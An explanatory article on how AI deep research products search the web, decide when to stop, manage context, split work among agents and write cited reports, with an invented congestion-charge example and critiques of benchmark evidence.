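# Deep research products: how they search the web and write cited reports, and what their evaluation should measure

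## What is a deep research product?

A deep research product is an AI service that takes a question, searches and reads the web for a few minutes to about an hour, and returns a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer one, usually with "Deep Research" in the name. People use them for work that used to take an afternoon of browsing, such as reviewing literature, studying a company's competitors, researching a firm before a possible acquisition, or choosing a car. The products are heavily used. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled its benchmark tasks from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's product alone.

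OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains how ChatGPT's version works. The user describes the result they want and can attach files, name websites to rely on, or let the system read a connected Google Drive. ChatGPT may ask a question or two to clarify the goal, then proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can watch the research as it runs and interrupt to change its focus. The final report has a table of contents, a list of sources and a history of the research, and the user can download it as a Word file or a PDF.

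Google's version works in much the same way. In its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google estimates that a typical request takes about 80 searches and costs $1 to $3. A bigger job on the "Max" version might take up to 160 searches and cost $3 to $7. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and none may run longer than 60.

### The basic terms

A deep research product is built on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise and write. The model can only produce text, so it reaches the web through tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format, such as a request to search for certain words, open an address or run code. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. A system that runs the model in a loop, with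 the model choosing a new action after each result until it decides to stop, is called an agent. In OpenAI's first version, the agent could search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code for calculations and graphs.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gemini's window holds a million tokens, but a single research session can go through hundreds of pages, and the plan, notes and draft have to fit in the same window.

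A rubric is a list of checkable criteria, often weighted, for grading a report. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine of these products, gives an example for a market analysis, which is whether an estimate of spending states the population it covers and its assumptions. An AI judge is a language model that does the grading. Both are used in training as well as in evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained its model partly on open-ended tasks that came with rubrics, and had another model grade the answers.

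The example from here on is an invented request to compare how congestion charges, the fees that drivers pay to enter a busy city centre, changed traffic in London, Stockholm and New York. The three schemes are real, but all the figures are illustrative. Suppose a transport agency's page reports an 18% fall in cars entering central London, a journal article reports a 20% fall in vehicles crossing the boundary of Stockholm's zone, and a newspaper reports a 10% fall for New York after a few months. Finding those numbers is retrieval. Synthesis is noticing that London's figure counts only cars while Stockholm's counts all vehicles, and that London's covers years while New York's covers a few months, then working out what can still be compared.

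### Search engines, chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation

Type the congestion request into a search engine and it returns a ranked list of pages. The user does the reading.

A chatbot that runs one search turns the request into a query, reads the top few results and writes a paragraph or two with links. That may be enough if one article already compares the three cities. Otherwise, the chatbot has only the results of that query, which might be five news stories about New York. OpenAI recommends ordinary search for quick facts and deep research for questions that need material from many sources.

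Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside text and giving it to a language model before the model answers. In the basic form, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the context window, and the model writes its answer from those. A support bot that answers from a company's manuals usually works this way, and the one-search chatbot works roughly the same way, with the web as its collection. Retrieval happens once, and the wording of the question determines which passages the model sees.

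In a deep research product, each result can change the next search. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes Google's loop as writing queries, reading the results, identifying what information is still missing, and searching again. For the congestion request, an agent might read that Stockholm first ran its charge as a trial and then switched it off for a year. The obvious next step is to search for traffic levels during that year, since a rebound would be good evidence that the charge caused the fall. A user who didn't know about the trial would be unlikely to ask for this, and a single search on the original question might not find it.

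In practice, deep research products overlap with RAG systems and with chatbots that search the web. Google's deep research product uses RAG alongside a million-token context window so that it can retrieve material from earlier in the session, according to *Gemini Deep Research*. Anthropic added web search to its chatbot, Claude, in March 2025. When it launched Research a month later, the new part was that Claude would run several searches "that build on each other" and decide for itself what to look into next, according to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025). The difference is therefore partly one of degree, and a system that runs eighty searches and writes a ten-page report is easier to classify than a chatbot that searches four times.

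### How the products arrived

Some years earlier, researchers had built systems that roughly covered the two halves of a deep research product, browsing and report writing. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from a team developing a deep research system at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, cites two of these systems. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model, answered questions by operating a text-only web browser and quoting the pages it found. STORM, a 2024 system from Stanford, researched a topic from several perspectives before writing a Wikipedia-style article about it.

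Google was first to sell the combination. On 11 December 2024 it gave paying Gemini users a feature called Deep Research, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes a feature that proposes a plan for the user to approve, searches repeatedly for a few minutes, and writes a report with links that can be exported to a Google Doc. OpenAI released its own product, called deep research, on 2 February 2025. It ran on a version of the o3 reasoning model that OpenAI had trained for browsing by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and it took 5 to 30 minutes per question. At first only subscribers to the most expensive plan could use it, for up to 100 questions a month.

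Perplexity, an AI search company, released the third product on 14 February. It was much faster, at two to four minutes, and much cheaper. Users got five free questions a day, or 500 if they subscribed (Engadget, *Perplexity has its own 'Deep Research' tool now too*, 2025). Two days later the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the three products "all do effectively the same thing", which is to collect information from many websites and use a model with a long context window to turn it into a report. Anthropic's Research, released on 15 April, was the fourth product in a little over four months.

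Since then, the makers have mostly changed the products' underlying technology and who can build on them. Google opened its agent to outside developers in December 2025. In April 2026 it split the agent into a faster version and Deep Research Max, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced in *Deep Research Max*. Both can use a company's private data as well as the web. Perplexity moved its product to a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in February 2026, according to Çıtak (2026) in *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*. By the middle of the year, if the small news site GMagazine is right, Perplexity had folded the product into Computer, a system that breaks a question into subtasks and divides them among more than twenty models.

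### What they run on in late 2026

It is hard to tell which model a deep research product uses. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page says the product uses "the latest models" by default, but it doesn't name them, and users can pick an older one. The best evidence therefore comes from outside testers, who have to record which model they used.

| Product | Launched | Most recent model on record | Reported by |
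|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | December 2024 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemini agent for developers | December 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haas and Tadepalli |
| ChatGPT deep research | February 2025 | GPT-6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Perplexity Deep Research | February 2025 | a mix of models, inside Computer | GMagazine |
| Claude Research | April 2025 | Claude Opus 5 | Wu and colleagues |

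Wu and colleagues published in November 2026 and collected at least some of their reports in September. The LongCat team published its own comparison that month, and its ChatGPT reports came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two groups' "ChatGPT" scores are for different systems. Google's two rows have a similar problem, because the same brand name covers a Flash model (Google's lighter, cheaper line) in one place and a Pro model in the other. The developer agent also lags behind Google's general models. At the start of November it was still the April version, while Google's sample code on the same page used a Gemini 4 model for follow-up questions about a finished report.

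Besides products from the four American companies, Wu and colleagues tested ones from Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Baidu (DuMate), MiniMax and Meituan, as well as GPT Researcher, an open-source program that anyone can run with a model of their choice. Baidu's product did not display which model it used, so they labelled its reports with the dates they generated them. Dating the other products' reports seems sensible too.

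### What the makers say it replaces

The makers all advertise these products as a way to save time. Citron promised hours of research in minutes, and Anthropic used almost the same words. Perplexity's announcement, reproduced in Gilbane's *From the Perplexity blog…* (2025), opens by offering to save "hours of time". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) made the strongest claim, a report "at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes, where a person would need many hours. The work is desk research, which means finding what other people have published, reading it and writing it up for someone who has to make a decision. Haas and Tadepalli suggest running Deep Research Max overnight so that a team of analysts has its due diligence reports (background checks on a company before a deal) ready in the morning.

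Google's evidence for the hours saved is in a footnote to Citron's post. The company estimated how long a person would need to read everything the system browsed, and compared that with the time the system takes to generate a report. Suppose the system opens 100 pages of 1,000 words each for the congestion request. A person reading 250 words a minute would need six hours and forty minutes to read them, so if the report takes ten minutes, the calculated saving is six and a half hours. If the system had opened 200 pages, most of them useless, the calculated saving would have roughly doubled, though a human researcher would have skimmed most of those pages and closed them. The calculation also leaves out the time the reader spends checking the report.

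OpenAI had better evidence, though it was internal. Experts in various fields judged that the system had automated multiple hours of difficult manual investigation. OpenAI also found that the model's pass rate correlated more closely with a task's estimated economic value than with the number of hours a person would need. Its explanation was that the things models find difficult differ from the things that take people a long time. If so, the time a task would take an analyst is a weak guide to whether the system did it correctly.

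A deep research report saves hours of work only if the reader can use it without redoing the research. A reader who doubts it has to go through the sources, which takes up most of the time saved. OpenAI warned at launch that its system sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Several generations of models later, Google's documentation still advises users to check the citations and to tell the agent to label missing figures as unavailable instead of estimating them.

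An evaluation should therefore measure the quality of the report, because the report is what the customer gets in place of an analyst's work. Counting searches, sources or minutes doesn't measure that quality. Neither do Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, the two public tests OpenAI advertised at launch, because their questions have short answers that can be checked against a key. Suppose the congestion report says that traffic fell 20% in Stockholm and 10% in New York, and concludes that Stockholm's charge worked twice as well. Both numbers match their sources and both links open the right page, but the conclusion is unsound because one scheme has run for years and the other for only a few months. A city official who reads the report may well set a congestion charge based on that conclusion.

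## How does the system search the web and decide when it has read enough?

A deep research product searches and reads repeatedly until its agent decides to stop and write the report. Most products also work on the question before the first search.

### Before the first search

A request to compare congestion charges leaves many details unstated. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, explains that in ChatGPT a smaller model asks the clarifying questions, then a similar model rewrites the request as longer instructions for the research model. In its sample prompt, OpenAI tells the rewriting model to keep every preference the user stated, to treat anything unstated as open instead of guessing, and to prefer original papers and official sites over summaries and blogs.

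For the congestion request, the smaller model might ask whether "traffic" means the number of vehicles or their speed. If the user picks the number of vehicles, the rewritten request would be for the change in that number in each city, based on the transport agencies' own figures where they exist. It would not specify a period, because the user didn't name one.

Developers who call the research model directly have to build these stages themselves. Otherwise the model starts researching with whatever it receives and never asks about missing information. Google's agent for developers has a planning stage, but it is off by default. If the agent misunderstands the request at this stage, it may waste eighty searches on vehicle speeds before the user finds out.

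### Three actions in a loop

The research itself needs very few kinds of action. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe it with three:

- `web_search` sends a query to a search engine and returns the top results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a line or two of text from the page).
- `web_fetch` takes an address and returns the text of that page.
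- `stop` ends the research.

At step t, the model picks its next action based on the history hₜ = (q, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), where q is the question, each o is something a tool returned, and each a is an earlier action. Once it picks `stop`, it writes the report from the question and the material it has collected. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark built around misleading evidence, uses a similar setup in which the agent can stop after any number of searches from zero to a budget of B.

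At every step, the model can either run another query or stop. It has to choose using only the history, which contains nothing about pages that no query has returned.

Real products have a few more actions. OpenAI's logs, for example, record searching, opening a page and looking for a phrase within a page as separate actions. Looking for a phrase helps with long documents. Here is how the congestion request might go, with the same invented figures as before. In each round, the system runs one search and, if anything looks useful, opens one page.

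| Round | Search | Page opened | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | congestion charge traffic London Stockholm New York | Newspaper article on New York | New York: down 10% after a few months. The other results are also about New York. |
| 2 | London congestion charge traffic official figures | Transport agency's page | London: down 18% over several years, cars only. |
| 3 | Stockholm congestion charge study | Journal article | Stockholm: down 20%, all vehicles. The charge began as a trial, then stopped for a year. |
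| 4 | Stockholm traffic after congestion trial ended | City report | Traffic rose again while the charge was off. |
| 5 | London congestion charge all vehicles | None | Results only repeat the 18% figure. |
| 6 | central London traffic counts lorries taxis cars | None | Still no figure for all vehicles. Stop, and mention this in the report. |

In round 2, the snippet might have said only that traffic fell 18%, and an agent that relied on it would never learn that the figure counts only cars. In round 6, the agent has to guess whether nobody has published a London figure for all vehicles or a better query would find one, because the history looks the same in both cases.

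The agent also has to choose which results to open, and a high search ranking isn't reason enough to pick one. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its research system consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search engines) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025). The same prompts tell each agent to compare what it has gathered with what it still needs before it picks the next tool. The notes in the table are an example of that comparison. In most systems, they are text that the model writes between tool calls.

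### When the reading outgrows the context window

Every page the agent opens goes into the history, so the model's input gets longer with each round. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, gives the example of a research agent that compares eight organisms used to study ageing by reading one review document on each. Each document is about 41,000 tokens long, so the full set comes to about 329,000, and a 200,000-token window would overflow around the fifth document. Models can have trouble even before that, because they get worse at recalling a given fact as the amount of text in the window increases.

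He describes three ways to make room. Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary once it reaches a set size, by default 150,000 tokens. Clearing deletes all but the three most recent tool results, by default when the history passes 100,000 tokens. The agent still has a record that it opened each page, so it can reopen one if necessary. External notes are files that the agent writes outside the context window and reads back later, even in a new session.

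All three methods lose information. Suppose the system compacts the congestion research after round 5. The summary "London −18%, Stockholm −20%, New York −10%" looks fine, but it omits "cars only" and "after a few months", which the agent needs to compare the cities properly. He warns that a summary can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. Clearing is safer as long as the page is still available and the agent goes back to it when needed. External notes survive both compaction and clearing, but they contain only what the model chose to record at the time.

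A larger context window, like Gemini's, postpones the problem, but a million tokens of web pages still contain a lot of text irrelevant to the question.

### Dividing the work among agents

Another way to save space is to keep most of the pages out of the main context window from the start. The best-documented product that does this is Claude Research, which Anthropic described in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

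A lead agent receives the question, plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory so that it isn't lost when the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, which are further copies of a language model with their own instructions, tools and context windows. Each subagent gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and boundaries for its part of the task. The subagents search at the same time, evaluate the results and send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can create new subagents or change its strategy. Otherwise it hands everything to a separate citation agent.

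Most of the reading therefore never reaches the lead agent. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party digest of the company's advice. For the congestion request, the lead agent could assign one subagent to each city. But the lead agent never sees the London page, so if that subagent leaves "cars only" out of its summary, the lead agent will compare figures that count different things. The lead agent should ask each subagent what its figure counts and over what period.

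Working in parallel also makes the system faster. Anthropic had the lead agent start three to five subagents at once, each using three or more tools at once, which cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or let subagents distract each other with updates. Anthropic addressed these problems mainly by rewriting the prompts.

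In the post's most commonly cited result, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents split up the list and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one search at a time, and failed.

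I wouldn't read too much into the exact figure.

Because the evaluation is internal, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun it or check whether its questions resemble what customers ask. The post also gives the gain without the two scores behind it, and a rise from 10% to 19% would mean something different from a rise from 50% to 95%. Questions like the one about board members also suit this design particularly well because they split into independent pieces.

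The comparison probably wasn't equal in computing power either. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If the evaluation followed that pattern, the multi-agent team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic itself says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

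*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same budget of reasoning tokens. Across three model families and five ways of organising a team, the single agent did as well or better, except when it had trouble using its context, which is the difficulty that a long research session creates. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that the task also matters. Standard multi-agent methods did worse than one agent on two coding benchmarks, where each step depends on the last, but splitting up the work looked more useful on the research benchmark Deep Research Bench II. So subagents probably do help with broad research questions, though some of Anthropic's 90.2% gain likely came from using more tokens.

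### What goes wrong, and how often

Yu and colleagues examined the trajectories of research agents to find out where the agents fail. They used 403 short-answer questions from four benchmarks and 100 report-writing tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For each step, software extracted the tool call and the reasoning behind it, and GPT-5 judged whether the call made sense. The researchers also read a sample of trajectories, grouped the mistakes they found into categories, and had GPT-5 apply those categories to the rest.

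They separate system-level errors, which are failures in using the tools or reaching a page, from task-level errors, which are failures of research. They counted the system-level errors for one open model, MiroThinker-30B, on the short-answer questions. Their figures for the four benchmarks add up to 7,242 faulty steps out of 19,574, or 37%.

| System-level error | Faulty steps |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool for the job, such as pasting an address into a search engine | 2,597 |
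| General tool where a specialised one was better, or the reverse | 2,030 |
| Page blocked automated readers | 1,127 |
| Tool name that doesn't exist | 647 |
| Broken or irrelevant search query | 542 |
| Malformed call | 120 |
| File type the agent couldn't read | 87 |
| Dead page | 42 |
| Other | 50 |

Dead pages and malformed calls were rare. The two biggest categories are in some doubt. Yu and colleagues say they gave the agent only two tools, search and fetch, but the tool list in GPT-5's instructions also includes a Wikipedia lookup and a search of archived pages. If the agent didn't have those, some of the "wrong tool" verdicts are unfair.

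The share of faulty steps is also a poor guide to whether the agent answers correctly. On GAIA, 72% of steps were faulty, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% were faulty, but it answered just 17% correctly. An agent that gets an error message can usually try something else, while an agent that doesn't know what to search for can keep making valid calls without finding the answer.

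The task-level errors on the same questions include a second model, GPT-5-mini. These are again totals over the four benchmarks, with one main verdict per question. (MiroThinker's column adds up to slightly more than 403 because of small inconsistencies in the published counts.)

| Task-level verdict | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 198 | 113 |
| Vague or repeated queries | 79 | 67 |
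| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |
| Relied on snippets without opening pages | 34 | 38 |
| Overlooked evidence it had already retrieved | 50 | 6 |
| Kept following irrelevant pages | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 43% of the questions and MiroThinker on about 4%, although both ran in the same software with the same tools. When a system stops therefore seems to depend largely on its model. MiroThinker kept searching, but its weakness was that it overlooked information it had already retrieved.

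The share of error-free runs closely follows the share of correct answers, which Yu and colleagues take as support for their categories. The two numbers were bound to be close, though, because GPT-5 could see the correct answer when it judged each run, and its instructions defined success as having retrieved everything in that answer. They still differed on XBench-DS, a Chinese-language benchmark, where GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly but had only 19 error-free runs. At least 22 of its correct answers therefore came from research that GPT-5 considered flawed, which checking the answers alone would miss.

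For reports, Yu and colleagues tested two open systems and used different error categories. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research ran on a model called Step-3.5-Flash. Of 100 reports from each system, 10 from Open Deep Research and 23 from Step Deep Research ignored contradictions between sources or relied too much on one source. Content that the retrieved sources didn't support appeared in 25 reports from Open Deep Research and 80 from Step Deep Research, while 51 and 7 drifted away from the user's request. Only 44 and 13 had none of these errors, and many had more than one. In the congestion example, the agent might drift by reading so much about New York's political fight over the charge that the report ends up mostly about that.

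The two systems differ in both model and software, so we can't tell which caused the difference in their results. GPT-5 also judged reports that GPT-5 had written. None of the four set-ups is a commercial product, let alone a late 2026 one, so the categories are more useful than the percentages.

### Knowing when to stop

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, directly tested when agents stop searching by deliberately breaking the search tool. Each question required two facts from its own collection of ten paragraphs, and the agents could take at most eight actions. In some runs, every search result was a paragraph from an unrelated question. The researchers also asked the models whether each result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that asking didn't affect the run.

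The models recognised useless results 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Telling the agents their budget or when to stop didn't help much. Smaller models tended to answer on the eighth action when told they had eight, and on the sixteenth when told they had sixteen. The larger budget roughly doubled their tool calls but produced no more correct answers. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. Enforcing the rule in the surrounding software, which removed every option except answering after five useless results in a row, raised every model's success rate on a broken source. For one small model, though, stating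 the budget gave better results overall.

A research product couldn't copy this rule exactly, because Haiku's 114 correct answers came from memory. That is fine in a quiz, but a report is supposed to cite its sources. After five useless results, a research product would do better to try a different source or write that the figure isn't available. Zhang and colleagues offered the models a second, slower search tool. Two models switched to it at the first useless result, but two others often stayed with the broken one.

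Other studies find that some agents stop searching too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written documentation, cites one study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, and another in which models relied on crude signals, such as the number of turns so far, to decide when to stop. These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because an agent that stops after a set number of turns will stop too early on a hard question and too late on one that can't be answered.

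*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a controller that handles both mistakes. It scores how much each new result adds and signals the agent to stop if the score stays below a threshold for several consecutive searches. If the agent tries to stop while more evidence would still help, the controller can keep it going. In the congestion run, rounds 5 and 6 added almost nothing, so the controller would probably have ended the search at about the same place. It would have been no better than the agent at determining whether the missing London figure exists.

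### Fast and extended modes

The cruder way to control when the system stops is to limit how much work it does. Developers using OpenAI's research models can cap the number of tool calls, which OpenAI calls the main way to control cost and delay. Google instead lets customers choose between Deep Research and Deep Research Max. According to Haas and Tadepalli, the standard version is for people waiting at a screen, while Max uses extra computing time to repeatedly reason, search and refine the report.

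| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | about 80 | up to about 160 |
| Input tokens | about 250,000 | about 900,000 |
| Output tokens | about 60,000 | about 80,000 |
| Estimated cost | $1 to $3 | $3 to $7 |

These are Google's own estimates for a typical task on each version. Google doesn't give separate times for the two versions, only the general 20-minute estimate and 60-minute limit.

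Max does up to twice as many searches as the standard version but takes in more than three times as much text, so it seems to read more per search. Google estimates that 50% to 70% of the input is cached, meaning the model has already processed it in an earlier call. If the rest is all the new text the agent reads, the standard version takes in about 900 to 1,600 new tokens per search, and Max about 1,700 to 2,800. The lower end is less than a typical news article. A search returns up to ten results, so the agent can't be opening many of them in full.

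It is hard to tell what customers get for the extra few dollars that Max costs. Haas and Tadepalli report that Max consults many more sources than the December 2025 version of the agent and picks up details that the older one missed, but a customer choosing today needs a comparison between Max and the cheaper current version. More searches would help with the congestion request if a London figure for all vehicles is on some page that the first eighty didn't reach. If nobody has published that figure, Max could run another eighty searches without finding it.

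## How does it turn what it has read into a report with citations?

When the agent stops searching, it has far more text than it can use. Google's estimates for Deep Research Max imply that the agent takes in roughly 270,000 to 450,000 tokens of new material in one session, while a 5,000-word report is only about 7,000 tokens. The report is therefore less than 3% as long as the material the system read, so the model that writes it has to choose what to include, put it in order and keep track of where each piece came from.

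Researchers have tested the writing stage less than they have tested searching. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of open-ended writing, which makes it hard to score. A system can do all its research properly and still fail at writing the report. In the congestion run, the agent opened the transport agency's page and noted that London's figure counts only cars, but the city official will learn this only if the report includes it.

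### Writing everything in one pass

The simplest design gives one model all the notes and asks it to write the report. Open-source systems often compress the notes first. For example, LangChain's Open Deep Research condenses the findings in one stage and writes the report in another, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Since one model sees the notes on all three cities, it has a fair chance of noticing that London's 18% and Stockholm's 20% count different things.

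The model can still overlook a fact in its notes, as MiroThinker sometimes did. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026), which describes a research system for companies, also points out that a single pass has no step for finding and fixing weak sections. If everything on New York comes from one newspaper article, this becomes obvious during the writing, after the system has stopped searching.

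Some systems avoid this by starting a draft early and rewriting it as evidence arrives, using gaps in the draft to choose the next search. The LongCat team sees three problems with that. The draft takes up space in the context window that could hold evidence, early findings can steer later searches, and each rewrite regenerates paragraphs that the new evidence doesn't affect. The first page opened in the congestion run was about New York, so a draft begun then could easily have become a report on New York with two other cities added.

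### Drafting an outline and changing it

An outline is much shorter than a draft, so it is easier to change. STORM, the 2024 Stanford system, wrote an outline before its article. In *ScaffoldAgent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems fix the outline too early, so it gradually stops matching the evidence. For example, an outline with one section for each city has no obvious place to compare the periods before, during and after Stockholm's trial, though that comparison may be the best evidence in the report.

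Newer systems update the outline during the research, but this can make a mess of it. As an agent adds a section for each new discovery, the outline fills up with overlapping or misplaced sections. Yang and colleagues call this scaffold drift, and their system tries to control it by allowing only three kinds of change:

- Expansion splits a section that is too broad and searches for evidence on each part. The Stockholm section might become one on the trial and one on the permanent charge.
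- Contraction merges sections that overlap, such as three separate explanations of how each city counts vehicles. It needs no new search.
- Revision leaves a section where it is but updates its purpose and looks for better evidence. It would suit a New York section that has only a few months of data.

After each change, one agent writes a trial version of the affected sections, and the system scores the result as U = λ₁R + λ₂S + λ₃G, where the λs are weights. R is higher when the new evidence is relevant and differs from what is already in the outline. S measures whether the outline is coherent, balanced and free of repetition. G measures mainly whether the trial text is supported by its citations and covers what the section is for.

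The system then works on the section v with the highest value of −ū(v) + c√(ln N / n(v)), where ū(v) is the average score of past changes to that section, n(v) is the number of times the system has visited it, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant. The first term is higher for sections where past changes scored badly, and the second is higher for sections the system has rarely visited.

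Suppose c is 1 and the system has visited London five times, with an average score of 0.2 because every search for a figure covering all vehicles fails. It has visited New York three times, averaging 0.6, and Stockholm twice, averaging 0.8. London's value is 0.48, New York's is 0.28 and Stockholm's is 0.27, so the system goes back to London. If London's average stays at 0.2, the system will go back four times in a row before it returns to Stockholm, even if nobody has published the figure.

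The research ends when the average rise in score over the last k changes falls below a threshold. That average depends only on the latest score and the one k changes earlier, because the scores in between cancel out. The two scores may belong to different sections, so a rise might only mean that the system has moved to an easier section.

Yang and colleagues report that ScaffoldAgent consistently beat existing research agents on two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and DeepResearch Gym. To do this, it writes a trial draft after every change. They acknowledge that having a model score each change requires more computation and makes the system dependent on that model's judgment.

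### Writing the sections separately

Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch splits up the writing as well as the research. Several planning agents each search briefly and propose a plan. A judge agent merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser makes the changes. The resulting plan, called a ResearchSpec, lists every section with its scope, its research questions, the cases it has to cover and some sources to try. The plan is final once software has checked that it is well formed.

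Each section goes to its own researcher agent. The researchers work in parallel, and each sees the user's question, the whole plan and its own assignment, but none of the other drafts. Each searches for evidence and then writes its section, including the citations. The agent that read the London page also writes about London, so there is no intermediate summary that could drop the detail "cars only", as there is in Claude Research.

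The software then joins the sections in order without changing them, even where they overlap. A Global Editor reads the full draft, decides which section should keep any repeated material, and lists conflicts and corrections. Local Editors carry out the corrections, each rewriting only its own section.

For the congestion request, the Global Editor would be the first agent to process London's 18% for cars alongside Stockholm's 20% for all vehicles. It could instruct a Local Editor to warn the reader that the figures measure different things. However, the Local Editors work only from facts and citations already in the draft, and editing doesn't reopen the research, so no agent would search for a London figure that covers all vehicles. The plan could have specified the same measure for every researcher, but only if the planners had anticipated the mismatch.

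Meituan's evidence for this design is fairly limited. In its development tests, combining several planners' perspectives helped, while refining the plan further had mixed effects. Extra editing raised the average automated readability score, but the trends differed between the two benchmarks. The system's overall benchmark scores can't show how much the design helped because Meituan also improved the underlying model.

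### Attaching the citations

Suppose the congestion report contains the sentence "Traffic fell 18% in London and 20% in Stockholm." It needs citations to both the transport agency's page and the journal article. It also has an error, since "traffic" should be "cars" for London.

The most direct method is for the model to add citations while it writes. It then has to match each number to the page it came from, perhaps a hundred thousand tokens after reading that page. In this sentence, it might cite Stockholm's city report for the 20%, which came from the journal article. The number would be correct, but a reader who followed the link wouldn't find it there.

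Some systems give the model a closed list of citations to choose from. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), each piece of evidence comes with a citation code, and the instructions tell the model to use only those codes and not to fill in unknown figures from common sense. If evidence is missing, the model can look through the candidate evidence again or state in the report that it is insufficient. This makes it harder to cite a page that doesn't exist, but the model can still put a valid code after the wrong sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues criticise systems that rely on models to cite their own work accurately, and RAG systems that never check whether a source is accessible, relevant and consistent with the claim.

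Anthropic's Claude Research uses a separate agent to add citations after the report is finished. ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks* describes how this CitationAgent goes through the research documents and the report to find the specific source locations for the citations. This lets the lead agent concentrate on the argument. The risk is that the citation agent starts from a finished sentence and looks for a page that fits. If the report wrongly says "Traffic fell 18% in London", the agent could cite the transport agency's page because it contains both "London" and "18%", which would make the error look like a checked fact.

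A system can also correct the text after writing it. *Wyvern* (2026) splits each paragraph into small claims and compares each one with the paragraph's references, starting with summaries of them. When claims fail this check, another agent rewrites those that are only imprecise and removes the rest. Finally, it adjusts the headings to match the remaining text. Wyvern could change "traffic" to "cars" in the London sentence, but it would not detect the error from a summary that left out "cars only".

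The third method reverses the order and collects the citations before there is any prose. Chien-Sheng Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, proposes a writer called ClaimWriter that works this way. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that are linked to their sources. For the congestion report, the extracted facts might look like this:

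| Fact | Source | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Cars entering central London fell 18% over several years | Transport agency's page | London |
| Vehicles crossing the boundary of Stockholm's zone fell 20% | Journal article | Stockholm |
| Traffic rose again while Stockholm's charge was off | City report | Stockholm |
| New York's traffic fell 10% in the first few months | Newspaper article | New York |

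A writer that follows this table closely won't mix up the two Stockholm sources. But if the extraction step had recorded the London fact as "London traffic fell 18%", the writer would copy the mistake and link it to the right page. The table also has no row for a conclusion such as "Stockholm's result is better established than New York's", because no source states it. The writer has to infer it from several rows, and readers can't tell from the links alone whether the inference is sound.

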